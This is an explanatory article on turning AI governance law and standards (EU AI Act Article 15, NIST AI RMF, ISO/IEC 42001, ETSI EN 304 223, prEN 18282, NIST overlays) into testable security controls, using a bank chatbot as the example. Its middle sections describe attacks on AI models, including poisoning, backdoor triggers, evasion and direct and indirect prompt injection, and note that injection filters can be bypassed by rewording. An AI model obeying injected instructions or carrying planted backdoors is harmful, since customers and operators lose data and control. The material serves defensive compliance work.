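# Secure AI lifecycle frameworks: turning governance standards into security controls, and drafting them with practitioners

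## What a secure AI lifecycle framework is

A secure AI lifecycle framework is a published set of security controls for AI systems, arranged by the stages of a system's life from design to retirement. A control is a specific technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk and that someone can check, such as an hourly limit on how many questions one account can send to a model. Security here means resistance to people who attack or misuse the system. For example, a chatbot that misquotes an interest rate has a security problem if an outsider can deliberately cause the error, and otherwise has an accuracy problem.

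These frameworks exist because laws and management standards mostly set out what an organisation must achieve and leave the method open. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, the United States and Asia. They found detailed rules on the structure of a risk assessment but too little operational guidance on carrying one out. A framework is meant to give engineers more concrete guidance for securing a particular system, while keeping that guidance linked to the law.

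### From a law to a working safeguard

Getting from a law to a working safeguard involves roughly six layers: the law, a management system standard, a risk framework, a control catalogue, the control itself, and the evidence for it. To see how they differ, suppose a bank in the EU puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot answers customers' questions about their accounts and gives them an initial assessment of whether they would qualify for a loan. The bank wants it to resist manipulation.

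*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act attaches duties to a system's intended purpose. A chatbot that only explained fees would probably be subject to little more than a transparency duty. Giving a loan verdict changes that, because the Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, and Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. These requirements don't specify which controls the bank's engineers should build. Whether following a standard would satisfy Article 15 is a separate legal question.

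A management system standard covers how an organisation runs a process rather than how it secures one system. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A bank that adopts it makes someone accountable for its chatbot, assesses the chatbot's risks and keeps reviewing the result.

A risk framework helps the bank decide how much a given kind of manipulation matters. The usual reference is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. It treats risk as a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. The bank might decide that it can tolerate a customer coaxing the chatbot into a rude joke, but not a customer reading somebody else's balance.

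With that priority set, the security team turns to a control catalogue, a general list of controls from which organisations select. The standard example is NIST's SP 800-53, which covers all kinds of information systems. An overlay is a selection from such a catalogue, adjusted for one kind of system or use. Some lists are written specifically for AI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, includes a provision that developers and system operators "shall" make sure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks. A developer creates or adapts the system, and a system operator deploys and runs it, so a bank that adapts a bought model and runs it is both. The provision is still a control objective, because it specifies the result but not the method.

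The control specifies the method. For example, the bank's engineers could require the chatbot's account-lookup tool to always run with the login of the customer in the conversation. Then even a message that fools the model can't make the chatbot open another customer's account.

The last layer is evidence, which here might be the tool's configuration and the transcripts of a tester who logged in as one customer and spent two days trying to get at another's balance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes this layer in a framework for its examiners as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". Most of the difficulty is in showing that they continue to, because if the bank switches to a newer model next month, the transcripts will be from a system it no longer uses. ETSI therefore recommends that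 developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

Real documents don't separate these layers neatly. ISO/IEC 42001 has its own annex of controls, and ETSI mixes broad objectives with specific measures. More importantly, no layer determines the one below it. Nobody can derive the login rule from Article 15, and ten banks starting from the same clause could arrive at ten different controls, some useless. Much of the work of making a framework is recording which control satisfies which clause, and the reasons for believing it does.

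### The stages of a system's life

ETSI divides its standard into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It matches these to the stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terms, as follows.

| ETSI phase | ISO/IEC 22989 stage |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Design and development |
| Secure development | Design and development |
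| Secure deployment | Deployment |
| Secure maintenance | Operations and monitoring |
| Secure end of life | Retirement |

Nine of ETSI's 13 principles fall in the first two phases, one in deployment, two in maintenance and one at end of life. Requirements in the early phases can still apply after launch, so these counts don't mean that security is mostly finished by then. For example, the requirement to create, test and maintain an incident management plan is listed under secure development, but a bank would need that plan most while customers are using the chatbot.

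*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the research organisation RAND, divides the lifecycle into four stages (design, develop, deploy, operate) and has a table showing which of 15 families of controls apply in each stage. Eleven apply in every stage, and the other four, including runtime monitoring, apply only in some. A lifecycle is therefore a poor way to sort controls into separate groups. RAND says the repetition is intentional because the same safeguard needs different treatment at different times. During development, for example, access control covers who can access the training data. Once the bank's chatbot is running, it also covers what the chatbot can access.

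### The attacks and where they enter

Most of the vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from a NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its current final edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks partly by whether they happen during the model's training or after its deployment.

Two kinds enter during training:

- **Data poisoning.** The attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data. If the bank trains its chatbot further on old customer conversations, anyone who has chatted with the bank has written a little of the training set.
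- **Model poisoning.** The attacker controls the model itself and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This happens mostly in federated learning, where many participants train one model jointly and send their updates to a central server, and through suppliers who add malicious code to a model that others then use.

The others target a model in use:

- **Evasion.** The attacker alters an input slightly so that the model misjudges it, often in a way that people don't notice. Researchers have got vision models to take stop signs for speed limit signs. A loan applicant might try something similar with a scanned payslip.
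- **Prompt injection.** The attacker writes text that a language model treats as instructions, overriding those of its operator. The direct form arrives in the user's own message. The indirect form hides in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an uploaded document.
- **Model theft.** The attacker obtains a copy of the model or learns how it works. One way is to steal the file. Another, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, is to gather information about the model by sending it queries.
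- **Extraction of training data.** The attacker gets a model to reveal material from its training set. A related attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a particular record was in the set, which can be damaging enough if the set consists of, say, customers in default.

An attack may cause harm long after it enters the system. In a backdoor attack, for instance, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger the error. The bank might miss the planted pattern during development but could still catch the attack in operation if someone checks the logs.

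Ordinary software controls stop some of these attacks. Access control protects the model file, and supplier checks help against tampered components. A bank also still needs to defend against conventional attacks on the platforms beneath its AI systems, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to older cybersecurity taxonomies. But conventional controls mostly look for unauthorised access, malformed input or faulty code, and several of the attacks above involve none of these. A poisoned conversation is a valid record, and an injected instruction is plain text in a field meant for plain text. Someone extracting training data may be a paying customer who sends permitted queries. Encrypting the data during training doesn't prevent this, because the data leaks through the finished model's answers. ETSI suggests limiting the query rate, which slows such a person but doesn't distinguish them from a busy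 customer.

The security of AI is also harder to prove than that of cryptography. Cryptographers can often show that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and that theorists have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. People adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. For a framework, this means a control that passed its test last year deserves less trust than an encryption routine that did the same.

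The list of attacks is still growing. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition in November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on AI agents, which take actions through tools rather than only producing text or predictions, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The bank's chatbot would become an agent once it could transfer money.

### What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave to others

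Organisations cite these two documents more than any others when they describe their AI governance, and neither is a list of security measures.

NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and sector. The first part explains how to think about AI risk and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The second part, the Core, has four functions, each divided into categories and subcategories. Govern covers policies and accountability across the organisation. Map establishes what a system is for and what could go wrong in that setting. Measure assesses those risks, and Manage addresses them in order of priority. In July 2024 NIST added a companion profile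 for generative AI, with twelve risk areas and, by Dhiman's account, more than two hundred suggested actions.

Security is thus one of seven characteristics. NIST's passage on it lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and the theft of models and training data as common concerns, and refers readers to NIST's general cybersecurity frameworks for guidelines. NIST also declines to set a risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation is ready to bear, because tolerance depends on context. This seems right, since a bank and a film recommendation service shouldn't accept the same rate of successful attacks. NIST advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, but mostly leaves them to decide what "unacceptable" means. Two banks could therefore both follow the framework in good faith and run chatbots that differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

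In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence". The new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which, Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*, directs federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The change of name doesn't mean that NIST has narrowed the framework to future systems.

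Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system. Clauses 4 to 10 follow the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and improving as ISO/IEC 27001, its older counterpart for information security. Annex A contains 38 controls under nine control objectives, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Annex C lists sources of AI risk, such as model drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), and Annex D covers use in particular sectors. An organisation must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people or society, assess that impact too.

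Accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, typically for three years with a check every year. The NIST framework has no comparable certification, which is useful to a company whose customers want outside assurance. The ISO standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. A customer could reasonably infer from the bank's certificate that the bank has a working procedure for deciding how secure its chatbot should be, but not that the chatbot has ever withstood an attack.

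### Who writes the frameworks

More specific frameworks fill the gap these two leave, and five kinds of organization write them. Governments and their agencies can back a document with law or supervision, though much of what they publish is voluntary. Formal standards bodies such as ISO and ETSI follow set procedures for drafting and approval, which take time. ETSI first published its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025, made them a European standard that December, and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Nonprofits such as OWASP, a community of software security specialists, can revise a document whenever they like. Industry coalitions such as FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance whose members include banks and technology firms, address their own members' problems. Vendors know their own systems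 well, and some, including the security company behind SAIL, sell products for the controls they recommend. The kinds overlap (the Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit with many corporate members), so the labels below are approximate.

| Framework | Author | Kind of author | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | Government | In force since August 2024, duties phased in to 2028 | Binding law |
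| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | Government | January 2023 | Voluntary |
| Control overlays for AI | NIST | Government | First proposed in 2025 | Voluntary for companies |
| Guidelines for secure AI system development | UK National Cyber Security Centre | Government | 2023 | Voluntary |
| Framework for bank examiners | OCC | Government | 2026 | Guidance for supervisors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Standards body | December 2023 | Voluntary, with certification |
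| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Standards body | December 2025 | Voluntary |
| AI Exchange | OWASP | Nonprofit | Continuously updated | Voluntary |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Nonprofit | 2025 | Voluntary |
| Securing the AI Lifecycle | RAND | Nonprofit | Undated | Voluntary |
| AI Governance Framework | FINOS | Industry coalition | Continuously updated | Voluntary |
| Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Google | Vendor | 2023 | Voluntary |
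| SAIL | Pillar Security | Vendor | 2025 | Voluntary |

A contract or a statute can give a voluntary framework legal effect. Colorado's original AI Act, for example, recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, which gave companies there a reason to follow one of them. That reason ended when Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, as Dhiman notes.

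## Turning a legal clause into testable requirements

The bank's login rule is based on Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which has three sentences. The first, in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The second requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. The third requires the solutions for AI-specific weaknesses to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

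Nobody can test the clause as written. The bank's team can start by splitting it into parts and writing down what each part means for the chatbot.

| Part | In the clause | For the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Not named | The bank, as provider |
| Duty | Be resilient, using five kinds of measure | Withstand specific attacks, each with a pass mark |
| Object | The high-risk AI system | The model plus its prompts, tools and data |
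| Attacker | "Unauthorised third parties" | Customers, outsiders, suppliers |
| Qualifiers | "Where appropriate"; suited to circumstances and risks | A written reason for each measure left out |
| Evidence | Not named | Test results, configurations, logs, drill records |

The clause doesn't specify who must act, because its grammatical subject is the system. Article 16 requires providers to make sure that their high-risk systems comply. The chatbot's provider would normally be the bank, which launches it under its own name.

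Defining the attacker is harder. A customer has permission to chat with the bank but not to manipulate the chatbot into a favourable loan verdict, so "unauthorised" presumably describes the act rather than the person. An employee who tampers with the training data may not be a third party. Recital 76 of the Act refers instead to "malicious" third parties. The sample pages in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* show that prEN 18282, a draft European standard for this clause, takes its definition of AI cybersecurity from that recital. Someone who fools the chatbot for fun is unauthorised but not obviously malicious. A cautious bank would write its requirements to cover all these people, since the damage is the same.

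The clause also leaves open how much resilience is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but neither requirement mentions cybersecurity by name. The bank therefore has to set its own pass mark for security and justify it.

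### Five responses to five attacks

Five responses and five attack classes make a grid of 25 cells. Preventing an attack means stopping it from succeeding, and detecting it means finding that it is happening or has happened. Responding means acting on it straight away, and resolving means removing its cause. "Control" has a narrower sense in this clause than elsewhere in security. The sample pages from iTeh Standards define it as a measure to limit, contain or manage an attack's consequences over time.

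"Model flaws" don't quite belong in the list of attacks, because a flaw is a weakness that an attacker exploits. Prompt injection isn't in the list by name, but it fits under evasion, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make the model make a mistake.

The grid below gives a typical measure for each cell. "None reliable" means that no known measure works dependably against an attacker who knows about it.

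| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data poisoning** | Partial: restrict who can contribute data | None reliable | Return to an earlier model | Retrain without the bad records | Limit what the model can decide |
| **Model poisoning** | Partial: vet suppliers, verify files | None reliable | Withdraw the model | Replace the model | Limit what the model can access |
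| **Evasion** | None reliable | None reliable | Suspend the session | None reliable | Limit what a fooled model can do |
| **Confidentiality attacks** | Partial: keep secrets out of training data | None reliable against slow querying | Suspend the account | None: a leak is permanent | Limit queries and detail in answers |
| **Model flaws** | Partial: review the design | Partial: test before release | Switch off the feature | Partial: reconfigure or retrain | Limit what the model can access |

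Specialists would dispute some of these entries, but the gaps exist. Vassilev and colleagues' point about missing proofs applies to most of the defences here. The draft standard also includes the principles that AI security techniques are more mature for some types of system than for others and that no one can eliminate all the risks.

Four of the seven gaps are in the detection column, partly because poisoned records pass as valid ones and a backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. A filter for injected instructions catches the phrasings its makers thought of, so an attacker can reword the message until it gets through. Evasion is also hard to resolve, because retraining a model against one successful input often leaves it vulnerable to variations of that input.

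The columns for responding and controlling have no such gaps, because those measures rely mostly on ordinary engineering, such as keeping old versions and restricting permissions. The Act lists the five responses without ranking them, but the bank should probably put more effort into limiting what a fooled chatbot can do than into making it impossible to fool.

Here is the data poisoning row for a chatbot that the bank trains further on old customer conversations. The numbers are illustrative, and a real bank would have to use its risk assessment to justify its own.

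| Response | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The training set contains only conversations with logged-in customers, and at most 20 from any one customer. | Submit an anonymous conversation and a customer's 21st. The pipeline must reject both. |
| Detect | Before each training run, screening flags at least 90% of poisoned records of known types. | Plant 200 such records in a copy of the data and count how many the screening flags. |
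| Respond | Staff can restore the previous model within four hours of confirming an attack. | Run an unannounced, timed drill twice a year. |
| Resolve | The bank can remove any customer's conversations, retrain, and show that the planted error has gone. | Poison a test model, remove the records, retrain, and try the trigger 100 times. |
| Control | The chatbot can't tell customers that they qualify for a loan if the bank's ordinary credit rules would refuse them. | Swap in a model rigged to approve everyone and submit 100 applications that the rules refuse. None may get a yes. |

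All five requirements are testable, but they aren't equally good. An attacker with 500 accounts can get around the limit of 20 conversations. The detection test shows only that the screening catches the kinds of poison the bank already knows about, so a 95% pass is little evidence that it would catch a new kind. The last test is much stronger because it assumes the attack has completely succeeded, so it applies however the attacker got in.

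"Where appropriate" lets the bank leave cells out. For instance, if it never trained the model on its own data, it could drop most of this row and rely on checks of its supplier. But if a cell only lacks a reliable measure, the bank should use whatever partial measure it has, record the measure's limits, and strengthen another cell in the same row.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to copy the clause and call it a control. myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an entry in an online control library still under development, has a close paraphrase of the Article under the heading "Control Description". That text gives engineers nothing specific to build and testers no criterion for failing a system.

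The same entry also drops the qualifier in Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The paraphrase requires them to be resilient without qualification, a standard no system meets. Dropping "where appropriate" from Article 15(5) also makes the requirement too strict, because all 25 cells become compulsory and the bank spends money defending a training process it may not have.

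Summaries can omit requirements as well as qualifiers. The European Commission provides a short explanation above the legal text, which it warns is not legally binding. The explanation mentions measures "to prevent cyber-attacks" and names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches. A team working from it would fill only four of the 25 cells and might have no plan for an attack that got through.

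A third mistake is to turn a duty on a system into a duty on a department. An auditor can confirm that "the security team is responsible for the chatbot's resilience" from an organisation chart, even if the chatbot is disclosing other people's balances. The compliance checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* partly has this problem. It restates the Article as a duty on the entity to "exercise measures towards" security and the other qualities, and one of its yes-or-no checks is whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A completed report of a failed test would satisfy that check. Every requirement needs an owner, but whether the system passes should depend on how it behaves.

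Careful people also make this kind of error. In *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, Fabiano (2026) assembled fourteen legal instruments surrounding the AI Act, checked the links between them in both directions, and found six incorrect article references and three inaccurate legal descriptions in the material. A bank could use the same method by having a second person trace each finished requirement back to its clause and check whether the clause requires it.

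### The draft standard prEN 18282

The bank shouldn't have to work all this out alone, because the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards with the technical detail that the Act leaves out. The one for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Contributors from OWASP supplied some of its material. Its abstract repeats the clause's five responses and five attack classes almost word for word. According to the abstract, the standard will also provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal.

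The table of contents roughly follows the order a bank would need. A provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. The measures come next, with a separate clause for each of the 25 cells. The draft then deals with testing, including what might trigger a new test during the system's life, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, and what counts as a pass. The last clause covers documentation.

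One principle in the sample from iTeh Standards applies directly to "where appropriate". If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative, as long as it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. A reviewer can then ask for that justification even for the cells with no reliable measure.

The draft probably won't remove the need for judgement. Its 25 cells are covered in about eleven pages, less than half a page each, and the clause on acceptance criteria is shorter than a page, so there is little space for numerical thresholds that suit every kind of system. The clause on threats to generative AI, including language models, is about a page long, though the draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. For a bank with a chatbot, that page may matter more than several of the longer clauses. The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity,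 so the bank would still need other standards for its servers and networks.

iTeh Standards lists prEN 18282 at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies collect comments. The draft entered that stage on 7 May 2026. The public enquiry ends on 15 July in Germany, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and on 14 July in Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The target publication date is 12 January 2027.

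It is less clear when the committee will deal with the comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which AI standards can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, leaving the committee to deal with comments in the next version. The Lithuanian Standards Board still lists a formal vote as the next step for this draft. If the committee skips it, errors that reviewers found in the summer of 2026 could remain in the first edition.

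### Which standards count in law

A provider can follow any standard, but only some bring a legal benefit called presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. The authorities would then have to prove that the system does not conform. Without the presumption, the bank can still comply by other means, but it has to prove that it does.

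Before a standard can provide this benefit, the Commission requests it, a European standards body writes and publishes it, and the Commission reviews it against the Act and cites it. Under Article 40, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements. A standard on record keeping, for example, can't support a claim about poisoning.

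| Standard | Subject | Written for the AI Act at the Commission's request? | Cited for the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security of AI systems | No | No |
| EN 18286 | Quality management system, Article 17 | Yes | Yes, October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) | Yes | No, still a draft |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard that companies are most likely to overestimate, because it comes with a certificate. The European Commission says it requested a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. Companies may still be able to reuse some of the paperwork behind an ISO certificate.

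Following ETSI EN 304 223 does not shift the burden of proof, though its status is more confusing. It is a European standard on the right subject, and ETSI is one of the three bodies that can write harmonised standards. But the European Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists the directives or regulations that the ETSI standard supports as "None". The bank can still use the standard's provisions to build good controls and offer the results as evidence.

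EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of AI providers, in support of Article 17. Its scope includes governance, documentation and consistency in how an organisation develops and maintains its systems. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its citation on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A bank that follows the standard gets help with Article 17, but no presumption that its chatbot resists attack.

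Fabiano notes that the Act also includes a separate presumption, limited to cybersecurity, which works through certification under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881. To rely on it, the bank would need a certificate from a scheme that covers the requirements in Article 15.

### The timetable

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start applying in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, which include access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the first group gained 16 months and the second 12. The bank's chatbot belongs to the first group because it assesses creditworthiness.

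Unfinished standards were one reason for the delay. Recital 2 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to the late preparation of standards and the late creation of national bodies and procedures for supervision and conformity assessment.

According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, the Commission's November 2025 proposal would have started the duties a set time after the standards and other specifications were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the bank's duties begin in December 2027 whether or not prEN 18282 is finished.

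The schedule could be tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If prEN 18282 comes out on its target date and takes equally long, it would be cited in mid-April 2027, leaving the bank seven and a half months to compare its controls with the final text, fix the gaps and repeat its tests. The Commission may well take longer to review a security standard than one on quality management. The bank would be wise to write and test its own requirements now, numbered by cell, so it can match them to the standard's clauses later.

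## Choosing and wording the controls

Once the bank has split a clause into parts it can test, it needs controls for each part. It could adapt a catalogue that security staff already know, as NIST is doing for AI, or start from a new baseline written only for AI, such as ETSI's. Either way, the bank must still do much of the wording itself, and small differences determine whether an auditor could ever find that the chatbot fails a control.

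### How a NIST overlay works

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls for dangers ranging from hostile attacks to natural disasters. Each control has an identifier, such as AC-06 for least privilege, the rule that nobody gets more access than a task needs. Some controls have optional enhancements, numbered in brackets, as in SI-10(05). Many also have parameters, which are blanks for details such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

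No organisation needs the whole catalogue, so NIST also publishes baselines, starting selections of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay adjusts the selection for one kind of system, so each organisation doesn't have to repeat the work. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay's author can add controls from elsewhere in the catalogue, modify them, fill in parameters and write guidance. The author can also remove controls that don't apply, such as rules about wireless networks for a machine with no wireless hardware.

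In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. NIST gives credit underwriting as an example, so this overlay would cover the part of the bank's chatbot that assesses loans. The part that talks to customers belongs under a planned overlay for generative AI. Organisations can use several overlays together.

NIST builds the overlay in three steps. It first matches the attacks and mitigations in its 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies which of those controls an organisation should already have, assuming the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to two example systems, one that predicts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' CVs.

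The outline has full entries for eleven controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline and get new guidance for AI, while the other six are additions. NIST lists 48 more by name only and warns that the list is incomplete. It removes no controls from the baseline.

The entry for AC-06, the least privilege control, is typical. An organisation on the moderate baseline already applies least privilege to its staff. The new guidance extends it to services, models, data pipelines and AI agents, and suggests giving the pipeline that trains a model a different identity from the service that answers users. An attacker who hijacked the service then couldn't use its identity to rewrite the training data. The entry also lists the lifecycle phases where the control applies (here, all of them), the assumptions behind it and the identifiers of the relevant attacks.

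This guidance isn't binding. All eleven entries change a control's "Discussion", which in SP 800-53 explains a requirement without adding to it. NIST's template also lets authors change the requirement itself, but none of the entries does. Only one, RA-05 on vulnerability scanning, fills in a parameter, and part of the value is "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so the organisation still has to choose the interval. Apart from the six added controls, an assessor working strictly from the requirements would ask almost the same questions about an AI system as about a payroll system. NIST could still change this, since the outline only illustrates the level of detail it has in mind.

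Some AI attacks also fit awkwardly into a control catalogue written before they were a concern. NIST puts advice about corrupted data and altered test samples under SC-05(03), a control for detecting denial-of-service attacks, where few people concerned about poisoning would look. Under SI-03(08), it recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as security tools check for SQL injection (database commands typed into a form). That is reasonable for a model that reads sensor data, because system commands have a recognisable syntax. It will be much less useful in the generative overlay, because an injected instruction can be an ordinary English sentence. The guidance for SI-04(02) relies on automated tools to identify poisoning and evasion, but reliable detectors for these attacks don't exist.

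The argument for adapting the catalogue anyway is that many organisations already have staff, procedures and assessors for SP 800-53, so they can add a new AI control to an existing security plan. Other US bodies have made the same choice. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* identifies the controls that AI affects within NIST's usual risk process, and the US Department of Defense has a tailoring guide with separate priorities for cybersecurity professionals and data scientists. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise extended its cloud catalogue to make the AI Controls Matrix.

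### What NIST has published so far

NIST plans overlays for five use cases, in four volumes, plus an introductory volume on method, NISTIR 8605.

| Use case | Planned volume | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | NISTIR 8605A | Concept paper and annotated outline |
| Adapting and using generative AI | NISTIR 8605B | Concept paper only |
| Security controls for AI developers | NISTIR 8605C | Concept paper only |
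| Using a single AI agent | NISTIR 8605D | Concept paper only |
| Using several AI agents together | NISTIR 8605D | Concept paper only |

The concept paper came out in August 2025. NIST aimed to issue a public draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for the introduction and the predictive overlay to the third fiscal quarter, ending in June 2026. Early in December, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed neither draft. Anyone can follow the work in a Slack channel. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. A bank with a December 2027 deadline could borrow ideas from the outline but shouldn't build its schedule around the final text.

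On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal usage. The scope hasn't changed, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

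NIST left its older documents unchanged, so anyone searching for the overlays needs both names. NIST's November draft of the attack taxonomy also has a new number, SP 2400-102 instead of AI 100-2. The overlay entries cite attacks by identifier without naming them, so NIST will have to recheck each entry when that edition becomes final.

### Writing a new baseline: ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's standard is sixteen pages long and doesn't require the reader to own a catalogue. It grew out of a voluntary UK government code of practice, which the government had revised after public comment. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives worked examples for that code. The standard covers all kinds of AI models and systems, including generative AI, but isn't designed for academics who build systems only for research.

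ETSI sets out numbered provisions under each of its 13 principles. For example, provision 5.2.4-2.1 adds detail to provision 5.2.4-2, and both are in clause 5.2.4, which contains Principle 8. An organisation that claims to follow the standard has to meet the provisions that use "shall", which are requirements, but may decline those that use "should", which are recommendations. ETSI's drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct quotations, which avoids confusion about whether it is stronger than "shall".

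| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 awareness of threats, 2 design for security, 3 threat and risk management, 4 human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 assets, 6 infrastructure, 7 supply chain, 8 documentation, 9 testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 communication with users and others | 4 | 1 |
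| Secure maintenance | 11 updates, 12 monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only stage where recommendations outnumber requirements, and one pair of provisions there is particularly weak. System operators "shall" log what users and the system do but only "should" analyse the logs for attacks and unexpected behaviour, so a bank could meet the requirement without ever reading its logs.

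ETSI divides the people involved into five groups: developers, system operators, data custodians (who control data permissions and integrity), end-users and "affected entities". One organisation can hold several roles, and the bank is also the custodian of its customers' conversations. A separate custodian role is useful even inside one company, because it gives the team that looks after customer records a formal say in how the chatbot team uses them. Custodians must, for example, make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. For twelve of the principles, ETSI states which groups are mainly responsible. Principle 10 has no such statement, although its provisions do specify who must act.

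Starting from scratch let the drafters include measures that a general catalogue might miss. If developers find an AI threat they can't resolve, they must tell system operators, who must tell end-users. Developers should also keep a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. They must also manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need. If the bank's model can read images but the chatbot only handles text, the bank could switch off image input to stop attackers from using images to give the model hidden instructions.

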